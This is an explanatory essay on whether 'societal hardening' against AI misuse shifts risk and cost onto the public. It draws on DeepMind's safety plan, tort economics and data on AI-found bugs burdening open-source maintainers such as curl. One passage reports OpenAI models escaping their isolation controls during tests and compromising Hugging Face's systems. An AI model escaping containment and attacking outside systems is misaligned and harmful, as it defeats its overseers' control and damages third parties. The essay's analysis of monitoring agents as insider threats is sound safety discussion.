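# Does Societal Hardening Shift AI Risk onto the Public?

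## What is societal hardening, and why do AI developers propose it?

Societal hardening means strengthening a society's defences so that a person with a dangerous AI capability still cannot easily cause severe harm. For example, a power company might repair security flaws in its control software before criminals with an AI model can find them, and a city might test its sewage for unfamiliar viruses. Governments and security engineers did this kind of work long before language models existed. Some of the companies that build the most capable AI models have recently begun to list it among the protections against misuse of their products.

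In AI policy, a developer is a company that trains AI models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Misuse means deliberately using a model to help cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by attacking a hospital's computers. Developers try to prevent misuse mainly with safeguards, which are measures they apply to their own models and services. They train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor use for signs of an attack, give some abilities only to vetted users, and guard the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) against theft. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Most of the safeguards then stop working, because users can train away the refusals on their own machines and nobody can recall the model.

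Much of the debate about hardening concerns software. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for instance to read private files or take over the machine. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Someone has to find the flaw and write and check the patch, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. Installation can be hard for an infrastructure operator, an organisation that runs an essential service such as a water utility or a power grid, because it may have to interrupt the service. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, depends on maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after a project and decide what goes into it. AI models can help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but they do not by themselves give maintainers more time or utilities a convenient time to install patches.

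### Section 5.7 of DeepMind's plan

In April 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan aims to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from causing "severe harm", meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. It defines AGI as a system as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper runs to 145 pages, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). Section 5.7 covers "societal readiness", the paper's term for societal hardening, in two short paragraphs and a list of seven examples.

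Most of the plan against misuse is to keep the wrong people away from a capability. The developer first works out in detail how someone might cause severe harm with a model, which is called threat modelling. From this, it sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which access to the model would significantly help an attacker compared with existing tools. It then tests the model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous work. If the model does badly, the developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If it does well, the developer has to add safeguards, and a red team (people who play the attacker) tries to get round them.

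This process ends with a safety case, which Shah and colleagues, following a British defence standard, define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. They describe one form based on the model being unable to cause harm and another based on measures that control its use.

Societal readiness covers cases where someone obtains a dangerous capability despite efforts to prevent it. Its stated aim is to keep the resources and skills needed for severe harm relatively high despite AI assistance. Suppose that an attack on a power grid takes a skilled team several months, and that a model that finds vulnerabilities quickly might cut that to a few days. If the grid's operator has already removed the flaws the model would find, the attacker again needs the team and the months. This is a fairly modest claim about the difficulty of attacks.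 Shah and colleagues make a stronger one in the paper's summary, where they write that such measures can help ensure that bad actors with access to dangerous capabilities "would not be able to cause severe harm". A society can do a good deal to keep attacks difficult without coming close to making severe harm impossible.

The other idea in section 5.7 is to use the dangerous capability itself for defence. A model that is good at finding flaws for an attacker is also good at finding them for a defender, and if the defender finds and fixes them first, the balance between attack and defence moves towards what Shah and colleagues call "a more secure equilibrium". This reasoning suits software, where a flaw that everyone has patched is useless to attackers, whichever model they have. It may not apply to other fields, and Shah and colleagues describe biosecurity as a domain where defence is especially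 difficult.

Their examples cover three fields:

- **Biology.** Detect pandemics early, either by analysing open-source data, as the outbreak-monitoring service EPIWATCH does, or by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and looking for fragments that multiply almost exponentially. Build a system through which people can report infections nearby, and follow their own risk, without giving up their privacy.
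- **Cyber defence.** Work with power utilities and similar companies to patch vulnerabilities, develop hardened software, and improve the systems that spot unusual activity on a network by cutting their false alarms.
- **Information.** Develop tools against scams, such as SynthID, which watermarks AI-generated content so that others can identify it, and tools against misinformation, such as "community notes for the entire internet" (on the social network X, users write such notes to add context to misleading posts).

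### What the section leaves open

Shah and colleagues are inconsistent about how much they rely on societal readiness. Their abstract and their first outline of the approach to misuse both leave out societal hardening. The outline names two kinds of measure, limits on how people can use a deployed model and security for its weights. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) also omit hardening from *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the company's post launching the paper, which covers protecting weights, limiting misuse at deployment and threat modelling. But the paper's section on safety cases lists societal readiness last among the components a developer can use to build its argument. A developer following this plan could therefore cite stronger public defences as one reason a release is safe.

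It would have trouble supporting that reason. The plan's red-team tests cover the ways an attacker might reach a capability: the ordinary interface, the fine-tuning service (which trains a model further on a user's own data), and theft of the weights. The plan includes no test of whether a utility has installed a patch or whether a city would notice an outbreak in time.

Shah and colleagues expect capability thresholds to change over time, partly because the infrastructure around AI systems is adapting to more capable AI. A developer must add safeguards when its model crosses a threshold. If better-defended infrastructure raised a threshold, the developer could release a more capable model before it had to add safeguards, and whoever had paid for the better defences would have relieved the developer of some of its work. Shah and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows easily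 from what they write, and much of the later dispute is about it.

Section 5.7 leaves most of the practical questions unanswered. Shah and colleagues open the chapter by describing it as a list of measures that an AI developer can adopt, so the developer is presumably meant to act. But several examples also need someone else to act, such as a utility that has to let the developer in and then install the patches. Shah and colleagues do not say how the parties should divide the work or who should pay for it. They also give no measure of success. They set no baseline for "relatively high", and only the example about false alarms mentions a quantity that an engineer could track. The section does not require a release to wait until defenders are ready, or allow one to go ahead because they are.

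None of this proves that DeepMind wants the public to pay. The paper is a technical research agenda that calls its approach exploratory and describes technical work as half of the picture and governance as the other half. But the section is consistent with two very different companies. One pays for a utility's patching and holds its model back until the work is finished, while the other publishes a free tool, releases the model and leaves the patching to the utility.

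### What DeepMind has said since

In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, a July 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan asked Albanie, a DeepMind research scientist and one of the paper's co-authors, about societal hardening. Using cybersecurity as his example, Albanie said that as AIs become more capable of attack, one way to reduce the risk of misuse is to "contribute those capabilities" to hardening many parts of society's infrastructure. "Contribute" suggests a gift from the developer, but he did not say whether he meant access, staff or money. He added that he was not well qualified to judge how vulnerable the infrastructure is. He worked mostly on the paper's background assumptions, so this is his own interpretation, not an official one.

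Filan then suggested that releasing models to the public might be doing the most to prepare society at present, since people learn what AI can do by using them. Albanie agreed that it was among the most effective ways to raise readiness today, though with trade-offs, and called it "perhaps a positive side effect". This is reasonable as a point about public awareness, but it would be odd to include in a safety case, because the release would then count as preparation for the dangers it brings. Albanie did not propose using it that way.

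The company wrote more about partners in its later statements. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) said that it would work with the British government on national cyber resilience and explore using two AI tools, Big Sleep and CodeMender, to find vulnerabilities and fix code automatically. In a June 2026 post, *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) mainly discuss a different danger, that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) working inside Google might act against the company's intentions. They treat such an agent as a possible insider threat, like an untrustworthy employee with an office key, and have other AI systems check its reasoning and actions. They look beyond the company only at the end, where they call for industry, policymakers and academia to make the security of agents a joint priority, and so to support cyber defenders and build "societal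 resilience".

The same day, DeepMind published a companion paper for policymakers, *Three Layers of Agent Security*, which covers single agents, systems of many agents and the wider ecosystem. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, the company also warned of a "narrow window" for settling security protocols before systems of many agents spread worldwide. Unlike section 5.7, Shah and Flynn's post names the parties who ought to act, but it doesn't specify what each should do or who should pay for it.

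In July 2026, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs acknowledged in *Our approach to bioresilience* that the potential misuse of AI is one source of biological danger, and called AI a critical tool for the response. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups.

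Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has come closest to tying hardening to the release of models. Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* quotes him at a summit in autumn 2026 urging that defenders get to use new systems to fix software flaws, "maybe before they're generally released". This tentative remark doesn't commit the company to anything, but it does put defenders' access before public release, which section 5.7 does not.

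### An idea wider than one company

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set out a general version of the argument almost a year before DeepMind's paper. Its authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stanford University and the University of Oxford. By adaptation they mean reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking its existence and how far it has spread as given. They compare this with climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means adjusting to the warming that comes anyway.

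Bernardi and colleagues' main reason is that controlling a few developers provides less safety each year. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing; two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. They think it is neither practical nor desirable for governments to oversee ever smaller developers.

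Safeguards also fail. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that, despite over 9,000 papers on making image classifiers robust to deliberately misleading inputs, an attacker with full access to such a classifier can still fool it easily. They doubt that developers can make language models totally robust either. Safeguards that work can also hinder honest users. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a model that refuses to discuss virology may frustrate a would-be bioterrorist but will certainly be less useful to students and medical researchers.

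*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts adaptation measures by when they take effect. One example is a terrorist attack on a power grid, carried out with AI's help. *Avoidance* makes terrorists less likely to try, for example because states have agreed to prosecute such attacks together. *Defence*, which includes patching, makes an attempt less likely to succeed. *Remedy* limits the damage after a successful attack, through backup power for hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid, and compensation for victims. DeepMind's examples in section 5.7 are about detecting and blocking threats. They don't include backup systems or compensation, the measures that matter most to people whom the defences have failed.

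Bernardi and colleagues also describe the work as a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI brings or makes worse.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them, including what they cost and whether they hinder beneficial activity.
3. Put the suitable ones into practice and measure whether they work, then return to the start with whatever risk remains.

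They call a society resilient when it has a strong capacity to keep this cycle going. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines resilience more broadly, as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Hardening is mostly about resisting shocks.

Bernardi and colleagues say more about funding than DeepMind does. They recommend that governments, philanthropists and private entities all contribute, but they don't suggest what share each should provide. They also recommend that governments give AI companies incentives to supply defensive AI, and that developers release their models in stages so that everyone else has time to adapt.

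Other developers now make the case with more urgency. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. The company wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to attack becomes widely available. It asks governments to encourage investment in cybersecurity and to require developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Its evidence includes an accident during internal tests with reduced safeguards, when its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

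Governments have taken up the language too. In October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, argued for a whole-society approach to resilience. By then, two British pilot projects had helped identify and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM.

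Critics object that hardening leaves governments, maintainers and infrastructure operators to pay for a danger that AI developers help create, and that companies selling security products benefit from the idea. Most are criticising the industry as a whole, Anthropic's Project Glasswing (which gives selected organisations a powerful model for finding vulnerabilities) or an August 2026 open letter calling for stronger defences, rather than DeepMind's paper.

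## What exactly does the charge of shifting risk claim?

The objection to hardening combines four claims. Critics say that a developer adds to the danger, that other people bear the burden of defence, that those people had no say, and that the prospect of a public defence makes the developer less careful. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a government might willingly pay for defences against a danger that a developer increased. A developer might also improve its safeguards every year while unpaid volunteers still deal with the flaws its model finds.

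### What would count as evidence

Whether a developer adds to the danger depends on what would have happened without its model. The claim gains support if the model lets attackers do things they could not do with existing tools, including older or freely downloadable models, or lets them act much sooner or more cheaply. A developer that brings a capability forward by six months adds six months of danger, even if a rival would eventually have developed it. Records of real attacks are weaker evidence than they seem, since a criminal who used one model might easily have used another.

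The claim about cost is mostly a matter of accounting. One adds up the money, staff time and unpaid hours that other people spend on defence, then subtracts whatever the developer gives them in cash, staff or free use of its model. It is hard to determine what they would have spent anyway. A water utility would have had to replace a twenty-year-old control system eventually, and criminals were attacking utilities before language models existed. Only spending that is extra, or that comes earlier than it otherwise would, counts. If there is no such spending, or if the developer covers it, the claim is false.

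Whether people had a say depends on whether anyone consulted the maintainers or the utilities before the release, and whether those groups could have delayed it. If a maintainer first learns what a model can do when the bug reports arrive, the charge is right about that maintainer. An agreement with the developer, or a law that sets conditions for release, would weaken the charge, though a taxpayer's consent through an election is fairly thin. The complaint is about fairness, so saving people money does not answer it. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, proposed judging liability by the risks that the parties impose on each other. Two drivers on the same road impose similar risks on each other, but a hospital imposes no comparable risk on an AI developer.

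The claim about carelessness is the hardest to test because it concerns a motive. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. The best evidence for the claim would be a developer relaxing its safeguards after public defences improved and giving those defences as its reason, for example in a safety case. It would count against the claim if a developer kept or tightened its safeguards as defences improved. If a developer relaxed them because a competitor had, that would prove little either way.

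The academic case for adaptation does not settle this last claim. Bernardi and colleagues take AI capabilities and their spread as given, which is sensible for comparing defences but leaves out the reaction that critics fear. Elsewhere in the paper they count a similar reaction as a benefit, because a society that has adapted can get more of the advantages of openly released models with less of the harm. So critics also need to show that the developer takes less care than it should, given the defences, and not just less care than before.

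### Accidents that both sides can prevent

An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who did not choose it and receive nothing for it. Economists developed much of the theory of externalities by studying road accidents. Vickrey's 1968 paper *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance* cited a study of 1958 accidents in Michigan, in which about 101,500 people had lost $178.2 million. They had received or expected to receive $93.6 million in compensation, which left $84.6 million with the victims. Some of the compensation came from medical insurance, sick pay and other sources unrelated to cars. Where the victim was a pedestrian, Vickrey regarded the uncompensated loss as a subsidy to the automobile. A hospital that pays to recover from an attack is in a similar position if it never used the AI model involved and the attacker could not have carried out the attack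 without it.

Vickrey also distinguished how much to charge the person who creates a risk from how much to pay the person who gets hurt, two questions that lawyers tend to treat as one. If a government reimbursed every hospital out of taxes, it would meet the complaint about cost, at least for hospitals, but give developers no new reason to be careful. Even a payment from the developer might not change its behaviour. Vickrey pointed out that car insurance does little to discourage any particular trip, because the driver pays the same premium whether or not he makes it. Likewise, a developer that gave a fixed sum each year to a defence fund would have no extra reason to hold back its next model.

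Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) gave an influential answer to the question of who should take the precautions. *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (Posner, 2005), a judge's critical reassessment, quotes the book's axiom that the main function of accident law is to reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. It follows that the law should put responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party is probably the developer if a model writes working attack code for anyone who asks, and probably the manufacturer if a water pump left the factory with the password "1234". Neither side in the debate about AI mentions the manufacturer much.

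Calabresi also asked whether a car accident is a cost of driving or of something else. Posner thinks we should ask instead whether to leave the loss with the victim or move it to the injurer. The argument about hardening would likewise improve if people asked who should pay for a particular patch, given what each party could have done, rather than whether patching is a cost of AI or of bad software.

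*Optimal Deterrence and Accidents*, an article on the same problem, recommends compelling precautions that are certainly worthwhile. When it is unclear whether a precaution is worthwhile, the article recommends giving the incentive to whichever group is best suited to decide. With AI, the knowledge needed to decide is split between the developer, which knows most about what its model can do, and the utility, which knows what it costs to shut down a pumping station for a day.

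Both of them can also reduce the danger, so economists call this a bilateral accident. Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) introduced the first formal economic model of torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), according to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*. In models of this type, the injurer and the victim can each pay for precautions, and both know the rule that decides who pays after an accident. The economist works out what each will do, whether their choices are stable, and whether those choices keep the total cost to society as low as possible.

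Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, added a distinction between care and activity. For a driver, care is how attentively he drives and activity is how much he drives. A negligence rule makes him pay only if he took less than due care. Drivers then drive carefully but too much, because a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. If drivers instead pay for every accident except those in which the pedestrian was careless, they drive the right amount, but careful pedestrians walk too much.

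Shavell proves that no liability rule leads both injurer and victim to choose the right amount of activity. Let *l* be the expected loss from each unit of the two activities when both sides take the best level of care, and let *q* be the part that the injurer pays. The injurer chooses the right amount only if he bears the whole loss, so *q* must equal *l*. The victim bears *l* − *q*, and she too chooses the right amount only if she bears the whole loss, so *q* must be 0. Both conditions can hold only if *l* is 0. Vickrey had already accepted that each driver in a two-car collision should pay the full cost of the accident, even though together they would pay for it twice. Shavell suggests combining a negligence rule with a tax on the injurer's activity.

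A developer's safeguards are its level of care, and the number and capability of the models it releases are its level of activity. A developer judged only on its safeguards could therefore have excellent ones and still release too much. Shavell thinks strict liability, under which injurers pay even if they were careful, suits cases where the injurer does something distinctive and dangerous, such as keeping wild animals, while the victims carry on a normal life. This favours the critics, since running a hospital is part of normal life and training a frontier model is not. But hospitals can protect themselves by installing patches, whereas people can do little to protect themselves from a neighbour's escaped animal.

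Shavell's analysis also helps explain why it matters that people had no say. In his model, customers who know how risky each seller is can go elsewhere or pay less, which is enough to make sellers careful even without liability. Strangers have no such influence. A hospital that buys nothing from any AI company can still be attacked by someone who does, and unlike a customer, it has no supplier to complain to.

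### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer releases a model that will cause an expected loss of 100 (the average over all possible outcomes) if nobody takes precautions. The developer can buy safeguards for 10, which halve the loss. The public, meaning everyone else, can buy defences for 20, which cut the loss by 60 per cent. If both act, the loss is 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20. The developer bears a tenth of the remaining loss, for instance through lawsuits, and the public bears the rest.

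| Precautions | Loss | Cost of precautions | Total cost | Developer pays | Public pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Safeguards only | 50 | 10 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Public defences only | 40 | 20 | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| Both | 20 | 30 | 50 | 12 | 38 |

Society does best if the developer buys safeguards and the public builds defences. But the developer buys no safeguards, because they cost it 10 and save it only 5 if the public has no defences, or 2 if the public has them. The public builds defences because it gains from them whatever the developer does.

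The public is much better off than with no precautions, since its costs have fallen from 90 to 56. But its share of the total has risen from 90 to 93 per cent. The developer's costs have fallen from 10 to 4, although it has done nothing. If the public bought the developer's safeguards for it, the public's costs would fall further, to 48, and the developer's to 2. That would be the lowest total cost for society, but the public would bear 96 per cent of it.

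Public defences also weaken the developer's motive to buy safeguards. Without public defences, safeguards that cost 10 prevent a loss of 50, so they are worth buying if the developer bears more than 20 per cent of losses. With public defences, the same safeguards prevent a loss of only 20, so the developer must bear more than 50 per cent for them to be worth buying.

This makes no difference to a developer that bears 10 per cent, because it was never going to buy safeguards, but it matters a lot for one that bears 30 per cent. Before the public acts, that developer buys safeguards and the public pays 35. The public then builds its own defences, because they would cut its bill slightly, to 34. The safeguards now save the developer 6 and still cost it 10, so it drops them, and the public ends up paying 48. The total cost is still 60, but 13 of it has moved from the developer to the public,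 so hardening has left the public worse off.

No division of the loss between the developer and the public would make both act. The developer adds safeguards to existing defences only if it bears more than half of the loss, and the public adds defences to existing safeguards only if the developer bears less than a third. Both would act if each faced the whole loss, as Vickrey recommended. A negligence rule would also work in this example if a developer without safeguards had to pay for the whole loss. Shavell found that such rules fail when activity levels matter, but the example leaves those out.

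### Where the example could mislead

The result about motive depends heavily on how the two kinds of precaution interact. In the example they are substitutes, so each makes the other less useful. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, call this alternative care and contrast it with joint care, where each side's precautions make the other's more useful. Some safeguards probably involve joint care. If a developer delays a model's public release for three months so that utilities can patch their systems first, the delay achieves little unless the utilities use it. Better-prepared utilities would then strengthen the developer's motive to wait. The claim about carelessness is more plausible for refusals and monitoring, which stop some of the same attacks as patches.

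The example also assumes that both sides know all the costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study cases where either party could prevent an accident but neither knows the other's cost of doing so. Each party's care also reduces the other's expected liability, so both are tempted to leave prevention to the other, and both do too little. They call this the "tragedy of common safety". Fines for breaking a rule of conduct avoid the problem, because a party that breaks the rule pays whether or not an accident follows.

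Another assumption is that the whole loss comes from this developer's model. Suppose instead that half of it would come from attackers using other models, which the safeguards cannot affect. Safeguards plus public defences would then cost society 60, the same as public defences alone. The public would still need its defences, but society would no longer gain from adding the developer's safeguards. The claim about carelessness therefore depends partly on the claim about added danger.

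A developer can also be right to drop a safeguard. Suppose the safeguards cost 25, including the trouble they cause honest users. In an undefended society, they would lower the total cost from 100 to 75, so they would be well worth having. With public defences in place, they would raise it from 60 to 65, and the developer would be right to remove them.

Several other simplifications probably favour the developer:

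- The example has no option to release a weaker model, or to release it later, so it says nothing about activity. It also leaves out the benefits of the model, which would favour release.
- The developer's share of losses stays the same however large they are. In reality a company can lose no more than it owns, so it would bear a smaller share of a catastrophe than of an ordinary accident.
- "The public" is a single party. Its bill can fall from 90 to 56 while a volunteer maintainer, who might never have suffered any of the loss, gives up every weekend to fix bugs.

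The example also doesn't show how real developers behave. Posner mainly criticized Calabresi for condemning negligence law without looking at how it worked in practice. Calabresi had asserted that workers' compensation greatly reduced accidents at work. Posner replies that it is unclear whether the change made any systematic difference, and that it may even have increased injuries by making workers less careful. Moral hazard can affect either side, and its size is an empirical question.

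### The older quarrel over "resilience"

Shavell explicitly leaves fairness in the distribution of costs out of his analysis. Scholars who criticise resilience care mainly about that distribution, and about who acquires new duties. In a well-known version of this criticism, *Resilience as Embedded Neoliberalism* (2013), the political scientist Jonathan Joseph argued that resilience had become popular with policymakers because it suits a style of government that encourages people to adapt, assess their own risks and take responsibility for their own decisions. He did not think that this was all there was to resilience. For example, a flood agency might hand out leaflets on preparing for floods instead of building a wall.

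Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) make a related complaint about chatbots in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. They argue that OpenAI's small notice telling users to check important information moves the work of checking from the company to the user. They accept that individuals bear some responsibility, and that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing false information from AI. But they think talk about individual responsibility tends to crowd out talk about structural reform, because public debate has limited room, and they cite studies of the climate debate in support. They do not discuss societal hardening, but their argument about crowding out could apply to it. One could test this by checking whether governments that spend more on defences become less willing to regulate developers.

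One reply is that resilience usually requires institutions to do more. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how well a country could withstand AI-related risks, though they acknowledge that the definition of societal resilience is controversial. Their possible indicators include emergency services, stockpiles of medicines and the impartiality of public services, most of which only a state can provide. They also include citizen preparedness and "cyber hygiene" (everyday habits such as updating software), so individuals would still have to do some of the work. But a government that tried to score well would mostly have to build up its own services and supplies, which is hard to describe as leaving people to cope alone.

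Adaptation can also put duties on whoever creates the risk. Bernardi and colleagues say that pedestrian deaths, for example, have fallen partly because of safety campaigns and speed limits, which drivers must obey, and not only because pedestrians became more cautious.

These replies work better against Joseph than against the critics of AI developers. The critics mainly complain that work moves from a company to hospitals, maintainers and the state, and their objections include paying for a more active state. Gandhi and colleagues' summary of indicators includes measures such as patching rates, trained staff and emergency plans, but not how much developers contribute. A country could improve its score every year while developers did a shrinking share of the work.

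## What has AI bug-finding cost the maintainers of open-source software?

The claim about cost is easiest to test on open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there. When the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote about this in June 2026, the count stood at 23,019 findings from Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws across 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them.

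The gap between 23,019 and 97 includes findings that nobody had checked, reports that had only just gone out, and flaws that maintainers had no time to fix, so it is less damning than it looks.

### From a report to an installed patch

ImageMagick is a free program that many websites use to resize and convert pictures. Claude found a place where the program copies text into memory without checking that it fits, so a specially made drawing could overwrite neighbouring data. Anthropic (2026) lists the flaw as high severity on its disclosure dashboard, under the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2026-33901.

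Anthropic does the first part of the work on a flaw like this by having its model search the code for candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities. Anthropic pays for the computing. Finding a vulnerability worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

The next step is triage, which means sorting the real flaws from the mistaken ones. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. But Anthropic also sends many findings to maintainers without this check. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company sometimes did this when maintainers asked. By November, its dashboard listed such requests as only one of the cases in which it did so.

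A maintainer who receives a bug report has to decide whether it is right. An ImageMagick maintainer needed 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Whether a report is right often depends on how people use the software, which is hard to tell from the code. For example, Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that manages automated business processes, as critical, but Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 for severity because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it.

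If the flaw is real, the maintainer writes a patch or reviews someone else's. In May Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. The maintainer then publishes a new version, often with an advisory (a public notice about the flaw), and may have to add the fix to older versions that people still use.

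The patch does nothing for users until they install it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* cites an estimate from Tuskira, a security vendor, that installation takes three to five months from the private report. One flaw in ImageMagick can affect eighteen or more packages that other people build from its code, and each needs a new build. Companies then commonly spend two to six weeks checking a patch to an ordinary package, since a fix can break something else. Applications with many open-source parts take longer because each part must be patched and re-released in sequence, according to a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery cited in Zorz (2026), *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*.

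### The count since May

Anthropic overwrites its vulnerability disclosure dashboard at each update, but Coopersmith (2026) copied the May wording to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The newest figures date from 2 November 2026.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, before any check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
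| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without the outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Flaws that projects patched | 97 | 629 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but over the same period the number without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers had replied to 91 per cent of reports in May and to 71 per cent in November. The fall is consistent with their complaints of overload, although some of the November reports had been sent only days earlier, which left little time to reply.

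Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November totals would have been higher, but the company discovered that many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. Presumably some maintainers had read about the same flaw twice.

Tuskira calculated from the May figures that maintainers were receiving about 16.5 reports for every flaw they fixed (1,596 reports divided by 97 fixes). The same calculation gives about 8 for November, and between 6 and 7 for the reports and patches added between the two dates. In May the programme was about nine weeks old, and most projects were still within the 90 days that reporters customarily allow before making a flaw public. According to Help Net Security's summary, Tuskira also treated all 1,596 reports as verified by outside firms, though Anthropic had sent most of them without that check.

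Anthropic's count of patches is a lower bound at any date. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic learns of those fixes only if it finds them by scanning with Claude. Anthropic also counts a patch only if it came after Anthropic reported the flaw. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

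Garrity, who works for the security vendor VulnCheck, also had trouble reconciling the records. When he checked, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its ledger of individual findings marked only 202 as fixed. So the patch count is probably too low, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

The 94 per cent confirmation rate covers only candidates that someone chose to send for review. These were unlikely to be a random sample, as the software supply-chain company Echo pointed out about the May figure. The rate also includes duplicates, and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they pose no threat in practice. Garrity found that, of the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, against 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. A maintainer who worked through the reports in Claude's order of severity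 would often start with bugs that maintainers consider less serious.

### curl

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over networks, has described the change in more detail than any other maintainer. He estimates that curl has more than twenty billion installations, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek*.

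Until early 2026, the main problem for Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, was false reports. The project paid a bounty for each vulnerability, and people sent in whatever a chatbot produced. In an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) described one report that blamed a function that did not exist for a crash that had never happened. curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled its reports. It returned in March, without the bounties.

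By then the reports had become mostly accurate and far more frequent. During 2025 curl received a report every 50 hours on average, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, and by April 2026 it was getting one a day. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share he could confirm as vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 per cent, slightly above the level before AI reports became common. About another 30 per cent were ordinary bugs. More than half were neither, and somebody had to study each of them to find that out.

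The load on maintainers kept growing. curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, all of low or medium severity, breaking the previous record of 11 from 2016. From 1 July to 3 August, the project accepted vulnerability reports only from people with a paid support contract, so that the team could have a summer holiday (Root.cz, *Projekt curl nebude v létě přijímat hlášení o chybách, vývojáři chtějí klid*). It also delayed its next release by two weeks, to 2 September.

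The team accumulated 24 confirmed vulnerabilities in the release cycle that ran through September, another record, although the cycle was two weeks shorter than usual. In his weekly letter of 9 October, Stenberg (2026) mentions that he also had to add each fix to three older versions. In his letter of 24 October, he wrote that about ten new reports were arriving each day (Stenberg, 2026).

Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours or days of work. Once the security team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. Several of its seven members work evenings and weekends, which Stenberg says he neither expects nor demands. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

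People who dislike AI often advise Stenberg to ignore AI bug reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) answers that the flaws are real and that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed. No law requires the project to fix anything, but its reputation depends on fixing them, and some of its developers sell support contracts that promise secure releases.

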